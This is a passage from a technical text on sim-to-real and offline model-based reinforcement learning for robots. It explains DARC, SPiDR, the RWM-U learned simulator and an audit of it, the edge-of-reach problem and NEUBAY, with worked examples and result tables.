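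p_real is unknown, and estimating it would require learning a dynamics model. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this with DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), which uses two classifiers, networks that predict whether a transition came from the real system or the simulator. One takes the state, action and next state as input, while the other takes only the state and action.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 simulated trials and 100 real trials of the same action in the same state. The simulated trials end in state s′ 500 times and the real ones 5 times.

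| Classifier's input | Real : simulated | Log of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| State, action and next state | 5 : 500 | −4.6 |
| State and action | 100 : 1,000 | −2.3 |
| Difference (Δr) | | −2.3 |

Half of the −4.6 comes only from having ten times as many simulated trials. Subtracting the second classifier's log odds removes that half. The policy did considerably worse when Eysenbach and colleagues left the second classifier out.

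The correction can also be a bonus. Suppose a foot slips 1% of the time in the simulator and 10% of the time in reality. The correction adds 2.3 to the reward for a simulated slip and subtracts 0.095 for a simulated step without a slip. Averaged over the simulator's own outcomes, it subtracts 0.07. This average is never positive, because it equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulator and the real system at that state and action. On average, DARC trains on a penalised reward in which u is that divergence and λ is 1, so the scale of the reward determines the penalty's relative weight.

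DARC's guarantee resembles the one in *MOPO*. Let R_max be the largest possible return, including the bonus for random actions. If the best real-world policy's return in the simulator is within 2R_max√(ε/2) of its real return, then the policy DARC is designed to find has a real return within 4R_max√(ε/2) of the best possible. With ε = 0.02, these amounts are 20% and 40% of R_max. The simulator therefore needs to be accurate only for the best real-world policy, even if it is wildly wrong about the policy that scores highest in simulation.

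Eysenbach and colleagues also assume that anything that can happen in reality can happen in the simulator. A deterministic simulator usually violates this assumption because it allows only one next state, and the real next state is always slightly different. They call this assumption the method's main limitation and suggest adding noise to the simulator or combining several simulators.

DARC was tested on four tasks in which the "real" system was a second simulation. In three, a robot arm, a cheetah or a four-legged ant had a disabled joint in the real version only. In the fourth, the real version contained an obstacle that the training simulator lacked. Policies trained in the simulator without DARC's correction did much worse than policies trained directly on the real version. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of direct training while using a fifth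 to a tenth as much real experience. Training in the simulator and then continuing on the real version did as well as DARC for the arm and the cheetah with a disabled joint. Learned dynamics models also did well on these two tasks, but poorly on the ant, which has 111 state variables.

One of their measurements shows model exploitation directly. On the arm task, they recorded the correction for the first 100,000 steps but did not add it to the reward. It fell steadily as the policy moved towards transitions that the real arm could not make because they used the broken joint. Once they added the correction to the reward, it rose and reached zero after about a million steps. By then, the classifiers could no longer tell the policy's simulated transitions from real ones.

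Another test had no task reward. A simulated humanoid could fall without consequence during training, but in the real version a fall ended the episode. DARC learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode, because transitions after a fall existed only in the simulator.

However, DARC regularly runs its current policy on the real system, one step for every ten in simulation, so a half-trained policy has to be safe enough to try. A small sample of real data can also mislead the classifiers. In the example with a true probability of 5%, ten real trials would contain no case of s′ about 60% of the time, and s′ would then appear impossible. Eysenbach and colleagues add noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent such overfitting. DARC performed poorly with little or no noise, and also with too much.

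If there are no real trials of an action, both log odds are unboundedly negative and their difference is undefined. DARC therefore penalises mismatches that appear in the data, but it has no built-in penalty for a lack of data, which ensemble disagreement is meant to provide.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes related methods that use limited real data in other ways. Some match the distributions of simulated and real trajectories, and others adjust the recorded returns for policies that learn to reach a requested return.

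### Variance across randomised simulators

Without any real data, engineers can still estimate how much the engine's predictions depend on parameters they are unsure of. Domain randomisation already produces many simulators that differ in their parameters, and *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses them as an ensemble. Its problem has a reward and a separate safety cost c(s,a), such as 1 for every step in which a robot overextends a joint. The policy must keep its expected total cost on the real robot within a budget d.

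SPiDR works as follows.

1. Draw a set of physical parameters for each rollout.
2. Let the policy choose an action, and simulate the next state, the reward and the cost with those parameters.
3. From the same state and action, simulate one step in each of n other simulators with different parameters.
4. Compute the variance of the n predictions for each component of the state, and add these variances up to get v(s,a).
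5. Record c + λv as the cost of the step, and continue the rollout from the state in step 2.
6. Train the policy to maximise reward while keeping the expected total of c + λv within d. Any algorithm for constrained problems will do, including the Lagrangian methods of the previous section.

Suppose four simulators predict a robot's speed after its next step. On a straight path they predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, with a variance of 0.005. In a sharp turn they predict 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, with a variance of 0.34. If the penalty is the variance multiplied by λ = 3, the straight step adds 0.015 to the cost and the turn adds 1.02, about as much as a safety violation.

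The penalty is part of the cost, not the reward, so the budget limits it no matter how high the simulated reward is. But a policy that never violates the safety rule can use its whole budget on uncertain steps. The penalty also does not correct overestimated rewards where the simulators agree.

As and colleagues justify the penalty by applying the telescoping lemma to costs. Let D(s,a) be the Wasserstein distance between a simulator's next state and the real one, and let L limit how fast the expected future cost on the real system can change from one state to a neighbouring one. Then

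real cost ≤ average over simulators of E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ,aₜ) + γL·D(sₜ,aₜ))]

If the right-hand side is within the budget, so is the real cost. The penalty in As and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ), which their lemma does not require and which makes the policy more cautious than necessary. The result covers only safety, not how much reward the policy gives up, and it assumes that some policy can meet the penalised budget.

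L and D are unknown, so SPiDR replaces γL·D with λv. A second theorem gives conditions under which this is legitimate:

- The real system and every simulator lie within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the average of the simulators.
- The states stay within a bounded region.
- The n predictions never agree completely. Their average distance from their mean is at least some positive constant everywhere.

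With high probability, D is then at most C₁v + C₂ε, plus terms that shrink as n grows. The term C₂ε does not shrink, because effects missing from every simulator stay missing when more of the same kind are added. A large enough λ can still make the penalty offset this term, because the third condition keeps v above a positive level in every state. But much of the penalty then no longer depends on where the simulator is wrong.

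The third condition is doubtful. As and colleagues defend it by noting that many real systems are noisy, but the condition concerns the simulators, and most physics engines are deterministic. For example, in one of their tasks, a cart must swing up a pole, and they varied only the strength of the cart's motor in training. If the action is zero, the motor exerts no force whatever its strength, so all the simulators should predict the same next state, and v should be zero. In the test, they also changed the length of the pole, which affects the motion even when the motor is off.

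They also construct a case in which plain domain randomisation breaks the budget although every simulator is nearly right. The policy makes one choice between two actions, and each may lead to a permanent state that earns a reward and incurs a cost at every step. With a simulator error of one percentage point, the probabilities of reaching it are:

| | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
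| First action | 51% | 52% |
| Second action | 50% | 51% |

The budget permits a probability of 51%. Training in simulation selects the first action, which earns more and just meets the budget, but in reality that action exceeds the budget.

SPiDR could fix this, but it would not detect the error. All the simulators share the error, and v is almost identical for the two actions because it measures only the randomness of the outcome. With γ = 0.99 and a λ of about 4, the penalty uses just enough of the budget to rule out the first action. With a slightly larger λ, neither action meets the budget.

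### Choosing λ

As and colleagues describe how they chose λ for their robots:

1. Record v during training in simulation to find its order of magnitude.
2. Choose a range of λ for which λv is roughly 1, assuming that the largest safety cost per step is also about 1. (They print this as 1/v ≈ 1, but only λv ≈ 1 gives the penalty the same size as the cost, which is their stated purpose.)
3. Start on the real robot with the largest λ in the range, and reduce it until the real cost is close to the budget.

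If v is typically 0.02, for example, λ should be around 50. Tests on a model race car used λ values of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 kept the cost within budget while the car still drove well.

The first two steps use only the simulator, but the third requires real trials. As and colleagues argue that a large enough initial λ makes even the first trial safe, and that later trials only recover performance. The λ required depends on how wrong the simulator is, which they leave to the engineer's knowledge of it. The procedure still has an advantage over most tuning of λ, because it starts with a cautious, high value and lowers it toward the right one.

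In a simulated task of balancing a pole, they also varied the range of motor strengths. Setting λ to 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range but reduced the reward somewhat.

### Results on two robots and six simulated tasks

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. On the Go1, the cost function assigned 1 to each step in which any joint passed 75% of its limit. They trained five policies per method and tested each policy in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

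SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots, while plain domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. SPiDR's caution did not reduce its reward much. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the other policies drove too fast and overshot the goal. When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with a different training algorithm, SPiDR again met the budget on the robot, and plain randomisation met it only in simulation.

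On the Go1, RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. This comparison is weak because RAMU used its default settings and trained in a single simulator. A more informative comparison, on the car, replaced the penalty with a stricter budget. Plain randomisation with a simulated budget of 7.5, or even 0, reduced the real cost but still exceeded the permitted one. With a budget of 0, training failed to find a policy that met it even in simulation. A stricter budget requires the same extra caution everywhere, while v concentrates it where the simulators disagree.

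The six simulated tasks are the best evidence on missing physics, because each test changed something that had stayed fixed in training.

| Task | Varied in training | Newly changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Motor strength | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Motor strength | Torso length |
| Four-legged runner | Lift and extension motors | Friction, torso density, turning motors |
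| Humanoid | Hip motors | Friction, knee motors |
| Point robot among hazards | Motor strength | Mass, damping |
| Race car | Throttle and other parameters | Tyre forces, detailed motor behaviour |

SPiDR met the budget on all six tasks, while plain domain randomisation and training in a single simulator both exceeded it on all six. On the race car, SPiDR was the only method that met the budget, although no training simulator included any interaction between the tyres and the ground. Plain randomisation still exceeded the budget when As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

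Running several simulators per step took little extra computation. Eight were enough to stay within budget on the three tasks used to compare different numbers of simulators, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32.

They also checked whether the penalty λv was as large as the error it was meant to cover. On each of the six tasks, the average of λv exceeded the difference between the training and test costs, though only barely on the humanoid. The check used averages along the trained policy's path, so λv may still have been too small at some states.

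Variance in one parameter can apparently protect against errors in another, probably because both have the largest effect in the same situations. On the cart and pole, v grew with the size of the action. Whenever the motor was on, v was highest near the upright position, where small disturbances make a large difference. On the race car, fast driving probably makes both the throttle setting and the missing tyre forces matter more. A policy that avoids such situations has a safety margin against many errors.

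This protection is absent when the missing physics affects the robot's motion but the varied parameters have little effect. For example, if a robot's motors weaken as they heat up during a long, slow walk, and no simulator models heat, the simulators may agree closely at every step. Then v stays small while the real robot's motion drifts from all their predictions, as with the shared errors of learned ensembles.

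## A learned simulator for a walking robot, and its audit

A learned dynamics model can also replace the physics engine used to simulate a real robot, with ensemble disagreement as the penalty. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a network called RWM to predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. They trained policies in this simulator without any uncertainty penalty and ran them on the real ANYmal D and on Unitree G1, a humanoid. Their follow-up, RWM-U, adds the penalty so that a policy can learn from a fixed set of recordings. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* describes this as, to its authors' knowledge, the first successful use of model-based offline learning on physical robots.

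### How RWM-U works

The state of ANYmal D consists of 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rate of turning, the direction of gravity as seen from the body, and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. An action is a set of 12 target angles, which the policy sends 50 times a second.

RWM-U is a *recurrent* network, meaning it keeps an internal memory and updates it at every step. It reads the last 32 states and actions and passes its memory to five small output networks, or *heads*, each of which predicts the next state. During training, the network predicts eight steps ahead from its own outputs, so its training includes some of the errors it will make in a rollout. It also predicts which parts of the robot touch the ground, because the reward depends on this, and whether the episode has ended in a fall.

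Policy training then repeats the following steps up to 2,500 times.

1. Run 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps each, or two seconds of motion.
2. At each step, let the policy choose the joint targets, and let the heads predict the next state.
3. Compute the reward, mostly for following a commanded speed, and subtract λ times the spread between the five predictions.
4. Update the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a training algorithm common in legged robotics.

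The paper defines the spread as a variance, but the code computes a standard deviation, and the first author has confirmed that the standard deviation was intended.

RWM-U differs from *MOPO* mainly in the length of its rollouts. *MOPO*'s short rollouts kept the policy close to the recorded states. In RWM-U's 100-step rollouts, the policy can move far from those states, so RWM-U depends much more on the penalty.

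### Results on the robot

Li, Krause and Hutter trained policies for ANYmal D on one million transitions, varying how many came from a physics engine and how many from the real robot. The scores below are from the real robot.

| From the physics engine | From the real robot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

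The best offline policy scored 0.91, clearly better than the 0.79 scored by the policy that recorded the data. A policy trained the usual way, in a carefully tuned physics engine, scored 0.88. The best offline policy's lead of 0.03 over it is about as large as the stated uncertainty of the 0.91 score.

More real data made the policy worse beyond a certain point. Li, Krause and Hutter explain that the real recordings lack risky but informative behaviour, such as falls. The recordings also have no contact labels, which adds noise to the reward, and the penalty alone did not make training on them stable. The method therefore still needs a physics engine for part of its data. (The appendix puts the real data at about 200,000 transitions in total, or one hour of walking, which does not fit the larger amounts in the table.)

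These scores do not isolate the effect of the penalty, but a test with different values of λ comes closer. Policies trained with λ = 0.2 earned high rewards in the simulator, but on the real robots they had unstable gaits and collided frequently. With λ = 1, the robots walked well, and with λ = 2, they stood still or made small, ineffective movements. The section on choosing the penalty weight described the same pattern in simulation. The paper describes the hardware outcomes without scoring them, but they suggest that raising λ tenfold is enough to go from too little caution to too much.

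### An independent audit

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined this system, working alone and mostly on a 2017 laptop. Li, Krause and Hutter had released their code, one trained copy of RWM-U and 200 seconds of recorded walking. Before training anything, Singh rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

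The audit is narrow. Its recording comes from a physics engine and shows one trotting gait on flat ground, with no falls. Singh had no robot and tested policies in a hand-built model of ANYmal D in MuJoCo, a physics engine. The policy that Li, Krause and Hutter released fell in only one of 80 episodes in that model, which makes the test at least plausible. No other group has reproduced the audit. The released copy of RWM-U may have been trained on the recording Singh used to test it, so its errors on new data could be larger.

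Disagreement between the heads ranked the simulator's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step rollouts. Part of this correlation arises because errors grow along a rollout, so anything that grows with time will correlate with them. But disagreement correlated with the errors more strongly than a plain step count did, and its correlation was still 0.42 after Singh held both the rollout and the step fixed.

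The size of the predicted spread was much less accurate. If errors are normally distributed and the estimate is calibrated, 68% of outcomes lie within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction. On the released model, 16% did at one step ahead and 4.6% did at 100 steps. Covering 68% of outcomes would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

### Why one weight cannot correct a growing shortfall

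A larger λ would correct for the spread if it were always 6.6 times too small. But if the spread is 0.1 at both the first and hundredth steps of a rollout, where the errors are about 0.66 and 3.1, it is 6.6 times too small at the first step and 31 times too small at the hundredth, so no single λ can correct for both.

| λ | Penalty at step 1 (error 0.66) | Penalty at step 100 (error 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
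| 6.6 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 31 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A λ that fits the first step gives a penalty almost five times too small at the hundredth. Raising λ to fit the hundredth step makes the penalty almost five times too large at the first, which may deter the policy from behaviour that the simulator predicts fairly well. Any value in between makes the penalty too large at the first step and too small at the hundredth.

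Singh found three causes of the shortfall. One is present at the first step, before any error can accumulate. The squared error at that step was 174 times what the spread implied (95% interval 82 to 255). As with any ensemble, mistakes that all the heads share add to the error but not to the spread.

The five heads of RWM-U share an unusually large proportion of the parameters behind each prediction, 89%, and all read the same memory. If that memory has lost some relevant fact about the robot's motion, no head can recover it. Singh also trained an ensemble of five complete, separate networks. At 100 steps, the spread of their predictions was about twice as well calibrated as that of the five heads, though still far too small.

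The remaining cause explains most of the growth. After each step, the released evaluation code averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to every head. Because the heads share one history, their spread at step 100 reflects only how much they disagree about the next step, even though the error has built up over all 100 steps. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

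The growing factor damages the penalty less than it might seem, because by the telescoping lemma the penalty only has to cover the simulator's one-step errors along the rollout, not the distance between the simulated robot and where the real one would be after 100 steps. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh's earlier paper on these measurements, makes the same distinction. It also notes that policy training uses a different kind of rollout, in which each imagined robot follows one head. Singh did not test the spread in those rollouts.

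The shortfall at the first step is therefore the clearer problem for the theory. A larger λ could correct it only if the spread were too small by a similar factor in every state the policy visits. Singh measured the shortfall in recorded states, where the robot was walking normally.

A separate correction factor for each step fixed part of the problem. Singh fitted the factors on nine recorded episodes and tested them on the tenth. With the factors applied, the released model's coverage was within ten percentage points of 68% at all six horizons tested. Large errors were still too common, since two standard deviations covered 84% of outcomes at 100 steps instead of 95%. On episodes that were not used to train the simulator, corrected coverage often missed its target. The correction also did not change how rollouts ranked by total penalty, so it would probably affect a policy mainly by changing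 the balance between penalty and reward.

RWM-U could not have switched to the kind of estimate that *MOPO* uses, the spread that each network predicts for itself. Its heads do predict a standard deviation σ, but on the released model this was 1,827 times smaller than the error one step ahead. The cause is the training loss. It draws a random sample from the head's predicted distribution, which has mean μ, and squares the distance from the sample to the true value y. On average, this gives

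(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the data. Training therefore pushes σ towards zero even if the robot's motion is noisy. The code computes these values but leaves them out of the penalty, so the mistake did not affect the policies through the penalty.

### Policies that fell or stood still

Singh then trained policies in several simulators and tested them in MuJoCo. In a pilot, a policy from the released model fell in 10% of episodes. Policies from three rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, although their returns in simulation were higher (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07). Each rebuilt simulator had only one network, so there was no disagreement between networks to penalise. The missing penalty may explain some of the difference in return, but the falls show that the high returns overstated how well the policies worked in MuJoCo.

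The main reason appears to be that the recording contains no falls, so the part of the simulator that predicts the end of an episode had no example to learn from. In the rebuilt simulators, the policies fell in at most 0.2% of their imagined episodes, but they fell in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo. Their imagined states and actions were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the policy that Li, Krause and Hutter released, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model.

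A penalty did not make up for a recording without falls, although it ought to help when policies go as far from the data as these did. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five heads, trained it on the same recording and switched the penalty on. Of two policies trained in it, one stood still and the other fell in every episode. Two policies are too few to show how often a penalty helps.

Singh next generated six million transitions in MuJoCo, including random motion and the behaviour of earlier policies that had failed. Trained on this data, a simulator with five heads predicted new MuJoCo transitions well. Eight steps ahead, its error was 0.097, compared with 0.39 for a forecast that the robot's state would not change. But over 2,000 updates of training a policy in this simulator, the average episode shrank from 228 steps to one. The policy had learned to end the episode at once because the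 penalty for disagreement was larger than any reward for walking.

Singh attributes part of this failure to the audit's own design. The audit scaled the state variables differently from the original, which gave body tilt and vertical speed much less weight in training. Singh also trained the simulator on only about a tenth of a full pass through its data, whereas the original code passes over all the data in every iteration. The result shows what a policy can do when the penalty is too large relative to the reward, but because of these differences it is not evidence that RWM-U as published has this fault.

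### Why a policy may end its own episode

The policy receives no further reward once an episode ends. If the penalised reward r − λu is negative for every action the policy could take, each further step lowers the return, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can.

Suppose that walking earns a reward of 1 per step, that λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, and that the heads disagree by 1.5 at every step. Then

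- walking for ever gives (1 − 1.5)/(1 − 0.99) = −50;
- falling at the first step gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The policy falls, and better training would not change this, because falling maximises the penalised reward. If the heads disagreed by only 0.46, walking would be worth 54 and falling 0.54.

The reward of 1 is invented, but the disagreements are realistic. While the policy from Li, Krause and Hutter walked in the released model, the heads disagreed by 0.46 on average. In the simulators that Singh trained from scratch on MuJoCo data, the average ranged from 1.08 to 2.04. Yet one of these simulators, trained twice as long on the six million transitions, predicted MuJoCo better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. A λ that works in one simulator can therefore be far too large in another, even if the second is more accurate.

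A policy can also learn to fall even if walking well would earn a positive penalised reward. Early in training it cannot walk, so it may earn only 0.2 per step while the heads disagree by 0.46. Its penalised reward is then −0.26 per step, and it may learn to end the episode by falling before it learns to walk.

The incentive arises only if the simulator can end an episode early. The halting state described in the section on forms of the penalty can create a similar incentive if its reward is zero.

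Singh's last experiment is consistent with this explanation. Singh fine-tuned copies of the released model briefly on MuJoCo data and trained policies in 18 of them. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original model did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Twenty fine-tuning steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure. Disagreement stayed at the original level only in copies fine-tuned for five steps on walking data. It predicted which simulators would produce policies that walked better than any measure of prediction error did.

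One possible reason is that higher disagreement increases the penalty for walking when λ stays the same, but Singh has not tested this. Fine-tuning might instead damage the simulator in some other way and raise disagreement at the same time. The comparison of disagreement with prediction error was also secondary, and the main tests Singh planned in advance were inconclusive.

### Removing the incentive

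The obvious remedy is to charge a cost K when an episode ends in a fall. In the example, falling at the first step then gives −0.5 − 0.99K, which is worse than −50 if K is above 50. In general, if walking has a constant negative penalised reward, K must exceed

(λu − r)/(1 − γ)

Another remedy is to add a constant b to the reward at every step until the episode ends. Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

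b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ · b/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty of b/(1 − γ) applied when the episode ends. A reward offset is therefore equivalent to a termination penalty, and an offset of 0.5 has the same effect here as K = 50.

Both remedies stop the policy from choosing to fall, but neither makes it walk. Suppose the robot could also stand still, with a reward of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.4 per step.

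| Behaviour | No termination cost | K = 60 | λ = 0.31, no termination cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall at once | −0.5 | −59.9 | 0.5 |
| Stand still | −20 | −20 | 7.6 |
| Walk | −50 | −50 | 53.5 |

With a termination cost of 60, the policy stands still, because standing has the smallest penalty of the behaviours that avoid a fall. The third column uses a smaller λ instead, so that the average penalty for walking is about the same as in the released model. Walking then has by far the highest return. But a smaller λ also gives the policy more freedom to exploit the simulator, so lowering λ is safe only if the high disagreement came from the scale of u and not from large errors.

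The effect of a termination penalty also depends on how well the simulator predicts falls. If the simulator almost never predicts them, as in the three single-network simulators that Singh rebuilt, the penalty has almost no effect. If the simulator predicts too many, the reward penalizes the policy for falls that would not happen. The policy from Li, Krause and Hutter hardly ever fell in MuJoCo, but it fell in 39% of imagined episodes in the simulator trained for twice as long on the six million transitions.

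An engineer can check for this incentive before training a policy. If a working policy is available, the engineer can run it in the simulator and measure its average reward and disagreement. Otherwise, the states and actions can come from recorded walking. If r − λu is negative on average, even good walking scores worse than an immediate fall, and the engineer has to change λ, the reward or the termination cost.

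## The case against explicit penalties

Policies can fail even when the simulator is perfect, which suggests that simulator error is not the only reason for a penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on the D4RL robots. They replaced the learned simulator with the physics engine that serves as the real system, and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The simulator then made no errors, so every uncertainty penalty was zero. Most of the policies collapsed, though they should have improved if simulator error were the only problem.

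MOBILE penalises the spread of value targets. Each cell below gives its score with the learned simulator, then with the perfect one.

| Dataset | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 74.6 / 72.2 | 106.6 / 17.2 | 87.7 / 7.2 |
| Mixed | 71.7 / 72.2 | 103.9 / 71.5 | 89.9 / 7.9 |
| Medium-expert | 108.2 / 84.9 | 112.6 / 6.1 | 115.2 / 7.7 |

(The paper prints the same score and the same spread for two of the halfcheetah datasets with the perfect simulator, so one of them may be a copying error.)

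### States that training never corrects

Sims and colleagues blame the short rollouts. Most penalised methods run the simulator for a few steps from a recorded state and let the value network estimate all later reward. Training corrects a state's value only when the policy acts from that state. The policy never acts from the last state of a rollout, but that state's value still goes into the training target for the step before. This does no harm if other rollouts pass through the same state earlier, but some states are so far from the data that a rollout can reach them only at its last step. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states.

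Suppose a robot moves along a line, one position per step, and the recordings cover positions 0 to 4. A two-step rollout from position 4 can reach position 5 and then position 6, but it ends there, so the robot never acts from position 6. Every step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, so the true value of every position is 10. If the value network estimates 50 for position 6, then moving there from position 5 has an estimated value of 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, and moving from 4 to 5 has an estimated value of 42.4. The policy learns to move toward position 6, and no experience corrects the estimate of 50. Because one network computes all the values, raising the value of position 5 can also raise the estimate for position 6, and the values can then grow without limit.

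When Sims and colleagues trained a policy on walker2d medium-expert in a learned simulator without a penalty, the estimated values passed ten billion. With γ = 0.99, values that high would require a reward of about 100 million per step, but the policy's simulated rewards averaged 3.96, the same as its true rewards. Errors in the simulated rewards therefore cannot explain the growth in estimated values.

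Sims and colleagues also built a small test in which a point moves around a plane. The simulator was exact, but rollouts lasted 10 steps and full episodes lasted 30. The policy improved at first, then drifted towards states it had never acted from, and eventually headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When they supplied the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

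Penalties may have worked partly by accident. Ensembles tend to disagree more far from the data, where the edge-of-reach states also are, so a penalty for disagreement also discourages the policy from seeking those states. This could explain why, on the jumping task in *MOPO*, a penalty based on the simulator's true error did slightly worse than the estimated one. But the penalty is only loosely related to whether a state is edge-of-reach. Sims and colleagues compared the *MOPO* penalty with the disagreement between several value networks, which is high at edge-of-reach states. The correlations on three datasets were 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27, so a linear fit would explain at most a quarter of the variance.

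Their own method, RAVL, has no penalty for simulator error. It trains ten or more value networks and uses their lowest estimate in each target. On the nine datasets in the table, RAVL averaged 96.0 with the perfect simulator and MOBILE 38.5. With the learned simulator, RAVL averaged 93.8 and MOBILE 96.7. Taking the lowest estimate is still a form of pessimism, so these results are evidence against penalising simulator error on this benchmark, but only weak evidence against pessimism in general.

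### How far the diagnosis reaches

Sims and colleagues go too far in concluding that all existing penalised methods would fail with a perfect simulator. They reason that these methods all become the same algorithm once the penalty is zero, but MOReL and many of the tuned versions of *MOPO* used rollouts far longer than five steps. An engineer with a perfect simulator would have no reason to stop so early. Policies trained on complete episodes in a physics engine, like those for the tokamak, hardly face the problem.

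The D4RL benchmark also favours the explanation given by Sims and colleagues. They acknowledge that learned simulators of its robots are very accurate over short rollouts, which leaves little error for a penalty to guard against. On tasks with camera images, where prediction is harder, they found that RAVL worked better with a dynamics penalty (λ = 10) than without one.

Their result still shows that, with short rollouts, a better simulator can produce a worse policy if the penalty was also hiding a fault in the value estimates. On walker2d medium-expert, they made the learned simulator gradually more accurate by blending its predictions with the true ones. The method from *MOPO* failed as the accuracy rose, even with values of λ up to 200.

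### Training for the average model

Ni and colleagues remove the penalty and lengthen the rollouts. Their method, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over a *posterior*, a probability distribution over models plausible given the data. It also gives the policy a memory so it can infer during an episode which model resembles the real system.

In the paper's two-option example, a policy with a large penalty always chooses the recorded option, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. The NEUBAY policy tries the other option briefly and then settles on whichever gives more reward. Over 100 choices, always taking the recorded option gives an average total reward of 50. If the other option gives the reward 30% of the time and the NEUBAY policy stops choosing it after ten attempts, the average total is 48. If the other option gives the reward 70% of the time and the policy stays with it, the average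 total is 70.

For robots, the method works as follows.

1. Train 128 networks on the recordings and keep the 100 that predict held-out data best. These stand in for the posterior, with equal weights.
2. Start each rollout from a recorded state, and give the policy everything that happened earlier in that recording.
3. Pick one network and use it for the whole rollout. (*MOPO* picks a new one at every step.) The policy then faces one consistent world that it can learn about.
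4. End the rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. There is no charge for reaching this point, and the value network estimates the remaining reward.
5. Train the policy and the value network on both the recorded and the simulated steps.

Long rollouts replace the penalty as the protection against overestimated values. After a rollout of H steps, the estimate for the first state is

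r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ · (estimated value of the last state)

At γ = 0.99, overestimating the last state's value by 100 adds 95 to this sum if H is 5, 53 if H is 64, and 0.6 if H is 512. In 21 of the 23 tasks with long episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps.

Ni and colleagues tested whether rollout length matters by ending rollouts sooner. When they set the limit at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement, rollouts lasted roughly one to ten steps. The average score on the twelve D4RL datasets for halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and value estimates were far too high. The failure appeared once both the penalty and the long rollouts were gone, which supports the diagnosis by Sims and colleagues.

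Simulator errors accumulate more over long rollouts. Ni and colleagues limit this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network to a fixed size. This caps the predicted change in the robot's state at every step, so a rollout can drift at most in proportion to its length. Without the rescaling, predictions on one halfcheetah dataset began to explode after about ten steps.

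### Adding the penalty back

Ni and colleagues also ran NEUBAY with a penalty. They divided the ensemble's disagreement by its average on the recorded data, so that a given λ means about the same thing on every dataset. NeoRL uses the same three walking and running robots as D4RL, but the policies that recorded its data varied their actions less. The Adroit tasks use a robot hand, and the AntMaze tasks use a four-legged robot in a maze. The last two columns leave out datasets on which the method scored about zero.

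| λ | D4RL, three robots | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

No single λ gave a clear improvement on any of the four benchmarks. But the comparison favours λ = 0, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without a penalty and did not retune them after adding one. On some datasets the right λ raised the score a great deal, from 54.2 to 105.8 on hopper medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper random.

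NEUBAY is also more cautious than its description suggests. It uses ensemble disagreement to decide how far to trust the simulator, so it too misses errors that all the networks share. Recorded steps usually carry at least half the weight in training, which Ni and colleagues call a softened regulariser. They also use the lower of two estimates for the value targets, but found that this played a secondary role.

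Long rollouts and penalties can also work together. ADM-v2, a method from the same year by Ni and colleagues, penalises uncertainty and simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In its tests, long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt when it was weak. Lu and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from tuning *MOPO*.

### Weighting models by how bad they look

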